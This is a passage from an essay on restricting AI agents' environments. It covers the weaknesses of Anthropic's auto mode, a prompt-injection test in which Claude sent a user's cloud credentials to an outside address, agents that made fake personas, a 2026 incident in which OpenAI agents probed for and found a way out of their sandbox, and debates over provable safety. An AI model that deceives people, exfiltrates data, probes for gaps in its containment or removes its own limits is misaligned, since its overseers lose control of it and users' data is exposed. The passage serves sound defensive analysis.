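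Anthropic later added an "auto mode", in which a model decides which actions to allow. It stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. That is useful against occasional mistakes but weak against a process that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Willison also reports an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. In a few runs Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

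In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) draw on a year of running a Microsoft agent that maintains cloud systems. They argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They would reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. As in Progent, the example's host could consult a person only when a draft needs wider permissions. That person should see the exact permission requested, since the proposer may have written the accompanying explanation.

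### Persuading someone to widen access

In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a request to run a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic's checks on the model are designed to catch actions that the user didn't ask for, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Only limits on file and network access would have reliably stopped Claude from sending the credentials.

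A human wrote that email, but AI agents have also begun to deceive people. Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligent AI might talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that people are so gullible. The email test suggests that persuasion may require less gullibility than they assume, since the employee only had to accept a plausible request from an apparent colleague, without deciding to release anything.

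One defense is to run the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no process outside it that could grant an exception. The first version of Claude Cowork used this design, but the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that talks to the model outside, while the code that the agent executes stayed inside.

### Removing the incentive or proving the limit

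Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such limits. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* argues that a sufficiently able AI would by default look for ways around them, because greater ability helps with almost any goal and a system that plans toward a goal will treat a block on self-improvement as an obstacle. Its designers would then have to anticipate every gap it might find. Arbital objects to making the block the only line of defense and concludes that designers need to remove the AI's incentive to improve itself, but it doesn't offer a method for doing so.

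In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. They propose that computers run only programs that come with a proof of safety. In the example, the proposer would submit each search tool with a proof that the tool never writes outside the draft. Finding the proof might be hard, but a small, trusted program could check it with little computation and would give the same answer whatever the proposer's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro would also put formal limits on changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

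Such proofs are becoming easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems could write code and prove it correct in 82% of test problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. People still have to check that the property proved is the one they want.

Peterson and colleagues likewise hold that formal security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". But they would combine access limits with other methods, including incentives and monitoring, so that each covers the others' weaknesses. They also want power spread among many systems and institutions that check one another. The host in the example is instead a single program that controls everything. A decentralized version might require several independent parties to approve any change to the permission file.

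They also warn that a manufacturer could build a hidden trapdoor into a processor, which no proof about the software would rule out. They suggest a reprogrammable chip with a randomized layout, but estimate that it would make computing at least ten times as costly, while even a 3% cost can discourage adoption. Developers' difficulties with CHERI suggest that changing existing software is another barrier.

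*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Its example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers used a verification tool to check the onboard software for internal bugs but had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. According to one analysis, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that a proof of safety shifts the problem to whether the model of the world is accurate.

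These objections are strongest against guarantees such as a proof that an AI will never help make a bioweapon. A limit on edits is a much narrower guarantee, because "no program except the host changes these files" is mostly a claim about software, like the lander's internal checks.

### What the 2026 incidents show about the dispute

Green's account of the OpenAI incident gives some support to the argument about incentives. Agents had been probing for a way onto the internet since about April. They were apparently trying to do well on a test rather than improve themselves, but this led to the same kind of search for gaps that Arbital predicts.

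Ordinary, unverified software was enforcing the limits, so the incident doesn't refute the argument for proofs. The company also made basic mistakes. According to Green, its staff saw a warning sign in late May and did nothing until early July, then rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a known flaw in its Linux kernel. Willison quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025 with suitable software could have escaped in a similar way. If he is right, the incident is better evidence of weak sandboxing than of what a highly capable system could do against a strong guard.

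*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the same split among commentators. AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as a failure to give the agents the right goals, while security specialists have mostly blamed neglected precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the OpenAI incident. They expect further investment in control to help more than further investment in alignment, but say control will need new research as agents become more capable.

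A proof can show that the editing process can't bypass the guard by a particular route, however capable the process is. The process can still search for routes through the parts the proof doesn't cover, and a more capable process will search them better. On seL4, those parts include timing channels, the host's code and the person who approves new permissions. Removing the incentive to bypass the guard would reduce the danger in all of them at once, but nobody yet has a way to prove that the incentive is gone.

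Removing a self-editing agent's incentive to seek wider permissions also depends on the guard. A developer would have to remove it through the model's training or instructions, and both can change. In the example, the proposer can edit the system prompt, so in the next round it can delete an instruction not to seek wider permissions.
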